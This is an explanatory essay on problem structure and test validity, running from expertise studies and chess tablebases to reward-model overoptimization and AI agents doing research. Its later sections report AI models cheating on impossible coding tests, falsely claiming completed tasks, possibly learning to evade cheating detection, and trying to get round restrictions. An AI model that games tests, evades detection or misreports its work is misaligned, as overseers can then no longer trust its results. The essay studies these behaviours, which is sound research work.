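The experts knew when to use the laws, as well as their names. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they could about problems involving, for example, an inclined plane. One novice listed the angle, the mass of the block, its height and the friction, and mentioned the conservation of energy only at the end, without saying how to use it. One expert started with Newton's laws and the conservation of energy, and gave the conditions under which each applies.

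The difference matters in a problem that Chi and colleagues used in another study, in which a block falls from some height onto a spring and the solver has to find how far the spring compresses. The expert saw that all the energy the block loses in falling ends up in the spring. The novice thought of two separate formulas, one for the weight of the block and one for the force of the spring. Take some illustrative numbers. The block weighs 10 newtons, it starts 0.8 metres above the spring, and the spring pushes back with 500 newtons for each metre of compression. If d is the greatest compression in metres, the expert's equation is

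10 × (0.8 + d) = ½ × 500 × d²,

which gives d = 0.2, or 20 centimetres. A solver who set the novice's two forces equal would get 2 centimetres. That is where the block will eventually come to rest, so it is a correct answer to some other question.

Seeing structure in a problem doesn't guarantee that the structure is there. The novices sorted problems as neatly as the experts did. They made 8.6 groups on average to the experts' 8.4, put nearly every problem back in the same group when they sorted again, and finished the first sort in 12 minutes, compared with 18 for the experts. These figures don't measure whether the groups were right, and taken alone they might suggest that the novices understood the problems better. In the second study, the novice grouped two problems under "conservation of energy" that mention energy but depend mainly on the conservation of momentum. His name and method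 for them were both wrong. We know this because physics provides an independent check on which law solves a problem. That check also makes it clear that the experts' knowledge made the problems better structured.

Schunn and Anderson's *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (1999) describes an experiment that Voss, Tyler and Yengo published in 1983. Participants had to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and were responsible for raising crop productivity, which had been low for several years. The four groups were political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialized in other regions such as Latin America, academic chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

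Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. The chemists did no better than the undergraduates, so general scientific training didn't supply the missing structure. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge, though, that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the facts needed to apply them.

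The specialists' knowledge gave them a breakdown of the problem, with reasons, but no way to test it. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the participants got no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether a long argument led to a better harvest than a short one. A long argument might just have made its author more confident. Outsiders would also find such arguments hard to check. *Toulmin's Model and the Solving of Ill-Structured Problems* (2005) analyzed experts' transcripts and found that the experts offered a lot of supporting material but almost never stated the general rules that took them from their evidence to their conclusions. The title of Wiley's paper *Expertise as mental set* points to another worry, that domain knowledge may fix experts on a familiar approach.

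Schunn and Anderson describe a 1993 study by Schraagen that comes nearer to measuring whether the solutions were good. Schraagen asked psychologists and students to design an experiment to find out what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists who didn't study taste were about as systematic as those who did, but other specialists in the field rated the taste researchers' designs as much better. The outsiders' designs were logical but unlikely to work, for practical reasons. So general training had given both groups of psychologists a method, but the taste researchers also knew enough about the subject to tell which designs would fail. Because the raters came from the same community as the taste researchers, the ratings would not have revealed a mistake that both shared.

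Schunn and Anderson's own experiment let participants see results. Four psychologists who studied memory, six who didn't, and 30 undergraduates designed experiments to choose between two explanations of the spacing effect, people's tendency to remember material better when study sessions are further apart. A computer calculated each experiment's outcome from a mathematical model of memory, and participants could then design another. Seeing results puts some of Simon's external environment back into the problem, and it is closer to how scientists find out which of their ideas about a problem are mistaken. Both groups of psychologists shared many general skills that the undergraduates lacked.

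### Chess with seven pieces

Computing power adds structure by making tests feasible, as the laptop did for the table with 30 statements. Chess is a much larger example. The programs of 1973 could only estimate the best move. Programmers have since built endgame tablebases, which list every position with few enough pieces and the correct result for each, so programs no longer need to estimate in those positions.

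To build one, a computer goes through every arrangement of, say, a king and a queen against a king, and marks those that are checkmate. Then it works backwards. If the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, the current position is a win. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the current position is a loss. The computer repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and those that remain are draws. Since captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, the computer has to build the smaller tables first.

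The most widely used tablebases are the Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man introduced in 2013. Bojun Guo finished computing the seven-piece set in 2018. The piece counts below include both kings, and the sizes are approximate.

| Pieces on the board | Size of the tables |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 gigabyte |
| Up to 6 | 150 gigabytes |
| Up to 7 | 18 terabytes |

The full set covers about 424 trillion positions. For any of them, a program can look up the result of each legal move and play one that keeps the win, without relying on an approximate score. The lookup takes a fraction of a second and requires neither a powerful computer nor any understanding of the endgame. The computing power was needed only once, to produce the results, which now work like knowledge that anyone can use.

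Even here, someone had to decide what "best" means. Under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and some theoretical wins take far longer than that. In 2012, a team at Moscow State University completed a set of seven-piece tables that gives the shortest route to checkmate and ignores this rule. The later Syzygy tables take it into account. Some positions are therefore wins in the Moscow tables but draws in a tournament.

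No one has extended the tables to the whole game, because each extra piece has made them more than a hundred times bigger and the game starts with 32. John Tromp has estimated that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, around 10³⁰ times as many as the seven-piece tables cover. Storing just one bit per position would take about 3 × 10³⁰ hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which together would weigh about as much as the Sun.

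It might be possible to solve chess without listing every position. Schaeffer's team solved checkers this way, by tabulating all positions with ten pieces or fewer and then searching forward from the opening until they reached positions in the tables. But chess has roughly a trillion trillion times as many positions as checkers, and nobody is close to a similar proof. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player, but they still have no definite test for the best move in the middle of a game. In most positions, they choose the move with the best estimated score.

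## How greater capability can make a problem less structured

Tablebases turned part of chess into a lookup, but someone who learns more about the rest of the game may find it less structured than before. Simon explains why with a simplified chess program. The program stores rules that each link a feature of a position to a move worth considering. On each turn, it collects the moves linked to the current position's features, looks ahead to evaluate each one, and plays the best.

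Suppose the store holds ten rules. The program can try all ten in every position, so we could write down its whole problem space before the game, and it would stay the same throughout. Now suppose the store holds 50,000 rules, and any one position brings up about ten. The program still works with about ten rules at a time, but they change after every move, and nobody can predict which will come next. In Simon's view, this program's problem will look just as ill-structured as the architect's, and for the same reasons.

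### A very large memory

Simon claims that any problem will appear ill-structured to a serial machine with access to a very large memory of potentially relevant information. "Large" means large compared with the amount that can affect the machine's work over a short period. "Potentially relevant" means that the machine might use any small part of the memory at some point, prompted by some feature of the problem. He even suggests that the size of the knowledge base may be all that separates ill-structured from well-structured problems.

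This is too strong if we forget the word "relevant". A grandmaster's knowledge doesn't make noughts and crosses any less tidy, because none of it applies. But it does describe what can happen to the architect with the furnace. His formula gave a heat loss of 22,500 BTU per hour, so a furnace that delivers 20,000 was too small. Then he learns about a thicker insulation that halves the loss through the walls:

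3,000 × 0.05 × 75 = 11,250 BTU per hour.

With insulation, the furnace the architect rejected is now big enough. But he has to compare the price of insulation with the price of fuel, and check whether thicker walls will trap damp or make the rooms too small. The client's request hasn't changed, but the problem is less structured than it was when the architect knew less, because he no longer has a single number to compare furnaces with.

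A problem can seem well structured partly because its solver is ignorant. Simon notes that solvers fit new information to the concepts they already have, and concludes that "the world as perceived is better structured than the raw world outside". An architect who knows only about furnaces will see every cold house as a furnace problem. When he learns enough to see other possibilities, he understands the house more accurately, but his problem becomes less structured.

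Simon defines "large" relative to how much the solver can use at once, so a bigger memory makes a problem less structured only if that amount doesn't keep pace. A current language model can take in hundreds of pages at a time, far more than a person can hold in mind, but it also draws on far more stored knowledge. Simon's argument therefore doesn't settle whether an AI doing research will find a given problem less structured than a human does, because that depends on which of the two quantities grows faster.

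### Resources from outside the problem space

A stronger solver may also think of something that the original problem space does not contain. The philosopher Max Black proposed a puzzle in which someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover them.

A program that can only place dominoes has a well-structured problem. The states are partial coverings, a move adds a domino, and the test is whether any squares remain uncovered. But the search may be long. A complete chessboard can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, and to show that the damaged board can't be covered at all, the program has to rule out every way of starting.

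A person might remember that chessboards have colours. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it.

The colours are not in the program's description of the problem, and thinking of them breaks Simon's condition about new knowledge. So the puzzle is well-structured for the program that has to search through placements, but ill-structured for the person who solves it in a minute. Simon did not find this odd, because a problem that takes too much computation in one space may be easy for a solver who "has the wits to" use knowledge from another.

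The loss of structure can be temporary. Once somebody has mentioned the colours, we can add them to the representation, and the problem becomes a matter of counting. The consequences last longer for someone who sets problems for a stronger solver, because any list of what the solver may use is complete only until the solver thinks of something else. The new resource may be welcome, like the colours, or it may be something the setter would have forbidden had they thought of it. If it is something they would have forbidden, the solver can pass the test without doing what the setter wanted, because the setter wrote the test without considering that resource.

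### Tests that fail under a longer search

A test can be definite, mechanical and easy to run, and still accept some wrong answers. This matters more when the solver tries more candidates. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 passes the test wrongly. The chance that at least one of ten candidates does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. For 10,000 candidates it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) used searches this long, drawing 10,000 answers from a model for each of a set of maths problems.

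A wrong answer that passes does no harm if the solver has already found a right one and stopped. To see the overall effect, imagine 100 tasks. On 50 easy ones, 30% of the solver's candidates are correct. On 50 hard ones, only one in 10,000 is. One candidate in 1,000 passes wrongly on both kinds, and the solver hands in the first candidate that passes. On average, this happens:

| Attempts allowed per task | Chance that this many candidates include a wrong pass | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
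|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 48 | 1 | 51 |
| 100 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 53 | 30 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 54 | 46 | 0 |

The longest search finds six more right answers than the shortest, but also 45 more wrong ones. With ten attempts per task, an answer that passes the test is almost certainly right. With 10,000, it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though the test is the same. Easy tasks need few attempts, so the extra attempts all go to hard tasks, where wrong answers that pass outnumber right ones by ten to one.

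Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short computer programs written by language models. They accepted a program if it passed a standard set of tests, then checked it against a much larger hidden set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts a model had. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. If wrong programs did enough harm, the best number was zero.

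The same experiments show that greater capability can also make a test more reliable. Models that were more accurate on a single attempt also produced fewer incorrect programs that passed the tests. As a result, some weak models couldn't match one attempt by a strong model however long they searched. A pass was less trustworthy after more search, but more trustworthy when it came from a more skilled model. A stronger AI researcher will probably be more skilled and also search more, so we can't tell from its strength alone whether an old test will still work.

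Tests can also reject good answers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a test suite for coding agents. In 24 cases the suite rejected correct work, and in two it accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of them. A weak solver rarely finds a correct answer that the test's author didn't foresee, so defects like these may go unnoticed until a stronger solver does.

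Some tests stay reliable however long a solver searches. As Stroebl and colleagues note, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a longer search for a proof does no harm. But the checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved.

### Pushing a score too far

Many tests give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and a solver can keep pushing a score up. AI developers often use reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices. Then they had a language model write n answers to a prompt and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, with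 n as high as 60,000. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose and then fell.

They fitted the true score with the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, purely for illustration. Picking the best of ten answers gives d = 1.18 and a true score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers, where d = 2. With 60,000 answers d is 3.16 and the score is down to 0.66, so the longest search does worse than the shortest.

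Random error in the small model can't explain the fall by itself. If the model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves of the same width, half of every gain in the score would be real, and the true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the small model learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in its training data. The model may learn that longer is always better, which is false beyond some length. The search reaches answers that long only when it runs for long enough.

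Larger reward models withstood more search, as did reward models trained on more data. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. In this experiment, the test failed because of the amount of search, whichever model did the searching. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warned that neither model was capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model. They thought their formulas might not hold for models that could.

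A longer search can still help when the score is approximate. Chess programs have generally played better when they looked further ahead, even with the same way of scoring positions. Looking further ahead applies the exact rules of chess more times, so the program finds real checkmates and losses of pieces. Picking from a longer list of answers adds no exact information like this, because the choice still depends only on the approximate score.

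Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that a formula of the same kind fits training methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much search a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

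√min(ln M, K).

The formula contains ln M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the solver has evidence about only that many. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and a solver can't expect to do better than the best answer it has evidence about. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises this ceiling by only about 41%. Since K is close to ln n − 1 when the solver picks the best of n answers, the formula also implies that the number of answers worth searching grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

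Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of people. The formula gives the point at which further search stops helping, but not how far quality falls beyond it. It gives one precise meaning to the idea that a learned test has a limited range, which depends on how much information went into the test. A solver that searches more widely can leave that range while its score is still rising.

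### Impossible tasks and an unreadable measurement

Developers sometimes give models coding tasks that have no honest solution. These are the extreme case of the hard tasks in the table above, because any solution that passes the tests is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results that developers published in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

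Cheating rates depend on a model's inclination to cheat as well as its ability. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the impossible coding problems, while Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model, cheated on 45%. When a prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Greater capability therefore doesn't always bring more cheating.

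Cheating can leave a test without a usable result. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The result depends on what one does with the cheating:

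| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's figure, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

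All three rows use the same model and answers but differ in what counts as a success. That choice made little difference for weaker models because they cheated less often. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

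A low rate of detected cheating wouldn't necessarily make the test reliable again, since detection is also a test that a model might game. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

A model's behaviour on impossible tasks is a poor guide to how often it misbehaves in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use, and describes these attempts as efforts to finish the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. It also tended to reason about how its work would be graded, which seemed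 to have modest effects on its behaviour. In both documents, Anthropic is assessing its own product.

Opus 5 was also more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. This can happen if a model declines to answer less often. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model gets 70 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 20, while a newer one gets 76 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 12. Right and wrong answers both increase as fewer questions go unanswered, as they did in the table of searches.

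### Less structured, but not always harder

Knowing more can leave a solver better off even when it makes the problem less structured. The chess program with 50,000 rules should beat the one with ten, if the extra rules are any good. The architect who knows about insulation will probably design a warmer house. In the studies of expertise, specialists did better than people who had less to think about. Simon says that a solver with a large knowledge base can deal with such problems effectively, provided that it can keep revising its problem space.

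This objection is right about apparent structure. But a solver can also lose a valid test or the ability to find good answers, and any of these three losses can happen without the others.

| Loss | Example | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent structure | The architect learns about insulation | They probably get better |
| A valid test | A solver makes 10,000 attempts at each task instead of ten | Slightly more are right and many more are wrong, and a pass no longer separates them |
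| Ability | A store of rules grows too big to search in the time available | They get worse, or arrive too late |

The last of these is a risk with a large memory. A program that checked 50,000 rules one at a time would take 5,000 times as long over each position as the program with ten. Simon's noticing mechanism avoids this by going straight from a familiar feature to the rules connected with it. Without something like it, a solver could play worse as it learned more rules.

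The architect notices immediately when his problem becomes less structured, because he has more to think about. But a test can stop being valid without the solver or supervisor noticing, because the scores keep rising and more answers pass. A falling true score doesn't prove that the solver has become less able. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the same language model would have given better answers if it had stopped searching sooner.

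To find out which loss has occurred, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the test. Stroebl and colleagues had a larger set of tests, and Gao and colleagues had a model whose scores they treated as the truth. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had only a trend and some other benchmarks. These were reasonable evidence of the model's ability, but if it could also cheat on those benchmarks, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

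## How AI systems perform on well-specified and messy tasks

METR estimates time horizons from tasks that a computer can score. Most jobs have no scoring program, so a model might do well on METR's tasks and badly at work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection and calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic, though it acknowledges that METR listed the differences itself. Several groups have since measured how much worse AI systems do on less structured tasks, and a few have also looked at whether the gap shrinks as models improve.

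### Sixteen kinds of mess

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues also checked about a hundred of their software and research-engineering tasks for 16 properties that make real work awkward. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

Some of the properties correspond to Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem. For example, a task gets a point if the solver has no ready way to check its answer, if the scoring involves hidden trade-offs, or if the solver can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect. Other properties, such as an opponent who exploits mistakes, have more to do with difficulty, so the score mixes the two. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

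Long tasks are harder for models whether or not they are messy, so the researchers first predicted each model's success from length alone:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the predicted success rate is 50% when t equals h. On the software tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with this prediction.

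The gap between tidier and messier tasks didn't obviously change over time. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. One extra point of messiness therefore lowered success rates by roughly as much as six months of progress raised them. This conversion is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but it suggests that progress on messier tasks was delayed rather than blocked.

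We can't extend the result very far. A research paper would score 6 to 12 points higher for messiness than the average task, and the formula subtracts 8 percentage points of success for each of those points, so it would often predict a success rate below zero. The researchers also chose properties they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the score may exaggerate the effect of mess and may fit later models less well. Once models do well, percentage points are a poor measure of the gap between tidy and messy tasks. A model that completes 95% of tidy tasks can gain only 5 more points on them, so the gap will tend to narrow even if the model has learned nothing specific about handling mess.

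### The same code, judged twice

A cleaner comparison keeps the work the same and changes only how it is judged. Programmers who want to change a shared project submit a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or turn down. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes an experiment with 18 real issues from two open-source projects, each of which had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them without seeing the tests that the human programmers had written.

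The model's code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had averaged for the whole job.

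Good documentation and tests are open constraints in Reitman's sense. A request for a new function may not mention them, but experienced contributors know the project expects them. The automatic tests covered only the part of the job that someone had already specified precisely.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a larger experiment, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions to real software issues with automatic tests. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written the code.

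The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect, so a model that had 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

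The low acceptance rate for human work also shows that the maintainers weren't applying a definite test. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they probably agreed on most of what makes code good and disagreed on the details.

The automatic tests can also reject good code because, as OpenAI points out, programmers write them to check one specific change. METR's maintainers checked 27 issues for this problem and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Correcting for it hardly changed the results.

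METR also found what it calls weak evidence that the gap between the two scores was widening. The maintainers' score rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, the maintainers' score rose faster. These results are compatible with a gap that is growing, steady or shrinking.

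From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly moved, but the reasons for rejection shifted. Many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, which the tests didn't measure.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept. A comment such as "please follow our naming rules" supplies a missing constraint, and a model that can use it may need much less structure at the start.

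### Questions with a missing fact

A solver can only ask for a missing constraint if it notices that one is missing. In April 2025, Fan, Li and colleagues tested this in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* with 990 maths questions that have no definite answer. In some, the solver had to evaluate a formula without being given values for its variables. In others, a question about pencils followed a story about cookies. For the rest, the researchers deleted a necessary fact from ordinary maths problems. A good response is to decline to answer or ask for the missing information.

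Models trained to reason at length before answering often failed to point out that a question lacked the information needed to answer it. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 thought for several minutes and answered 2. The table gives Fan and colleagues' results for school maths problems with a number deleted, with length measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

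| Model | Trained to reason at length | Length, complete question | Length, number deleted | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 55% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and all except o1 were less likely to point out the problem. They often noticed it early, but then reread the question, guessed what the user meant and carried on. The results also depended on how obvious the gap was. When the question had nothing to do with the story, o1 declined 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84%. On competition problems with a fact deleted, they declined 31% and 4% of the time.

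Later studies found much the same thing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reported that open and closed models declined only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information, although they did well on complete ones. The researchers then trained two open models on such questions. One of them, a version of Qwen3, declined 64% after training, up from 21%. It detected the missing information in 78% of cases, so it still sometimes answered questions it had recognized as unanswerable.

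People are better than reasoning models at declining to answer questions that lack necessary information. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave similar questions to people recruited online and analysed answers from 83 of them. A solver searching a problem space can stop as soon as it finds that its representation of the problem is missing something. The participants behaved roughly like this, spending no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did worse than people even though their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. They usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning. Versions of the same models without the extra reasoning training were better at declining.

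One explanation is that training on well-specified problems teaches a model to assume that every problem is well-specified. Tong, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (August 2026) by training the same models in different ways. The two maths columns show the percentage of complete problems that one of them, Qwen3-8B, solved. The last column is a score that gives most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for answering in terms of an unknown, and less again for declining.

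| Reinforcement learning | School maths | Competition maths | Missing-fact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 37.1 | 22.8 |
| On complete problems only | 93.9 | 64.6 | 8.7 |
| With a fact missing from about 30% of problems | 91.5 | 64.2 | 51.7 |

After training on complete problems, the model was much better at fully specified mathematics but much worse at recognizing when a problem was incomplete. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the missing-fact score fell even further, from 29.2 to 5.3. This makes sense, because rewarding correct final answers doesn't train a model to check whether a problem has one.

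The last row shows that the model could learn to handle both kinds of problem at once, with only a small loss on school maths. The model's score of 51.7 is slightly inflated, because the researchers rewarded the same types of response that they later scored. But the fall from 22.8 to 8.7 isn't inflated in this way, and Tong and colleagues found similar falls on two sets of unanswerable questions that other researchers had written.

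These questions are still much better structured than most research problems. Someone made each one by removing one fact from a complete problem, so it is clear what an adequate response would be. A researcher with the wrong measure of success or the wrong explanation in mind may get no clue that something is missing.

### Research questions without a scoring program

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human teams had already answered in papers that weren't yet public (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data encounters data unlike what it was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the human teams, who had spent months on the same questions, could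 judge the results.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the other 1 out of 6 (a strong rejection).

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled those of the human teams.

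The two agents went wrong when they interpreted their results. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ones that failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals that might detect unfamiliar data and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

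The agents could test their work to some extent by asking other AI systems to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important, adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. These results don't show whether the reviewer could recognize a good paper, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

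Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which might do better.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would have to do much of the work of making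 a problem well-structured, which the intern needs someone else to do.

Even the intern often needs human help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate small corrections from major changes of direction. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths, and researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

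These figures come from OpenAI's reporting on its own product. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge success and counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. This is reasonable for measuring success rates accurately, but it probably excludes much of the least structured work. The researchers also choose what to delegate, so success rates could rise because they have learned which tasks suit an agent, even if the agents have not improved.

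### Length, familiarity and structure

Models have clearly improved on messy tasks, but these studies don't show that general improvement closes the gap between tidy and messy tasks. METR found similar progress on both kinds of task up to May 2025, and its later comparison of tests with maintainers was too noisy to reveal a trend. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the gap grew or shrank depending on the training data. If that is true more widely, developers may be able to narrow the gap by training models on less structured work, but they would need a way to grade that work.

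It is also hard to tell how much of the gap is due to structure. The least structured tasks are usually the longest, and long tasks give a solver more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step of a project right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes. It will complete a 69-step project about half the time and a 500-step project less than 1% of the time, even if every step has a clear test.

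The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment worked on questions that had taken people months. Missing structure doesn't explain all of their failures, since both papers exceeded the conference's explicit nine-page limit. The length of the task isn't a complete explanation either. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they had the resources to do better experiments but didn't recognize that better experiments were needed.

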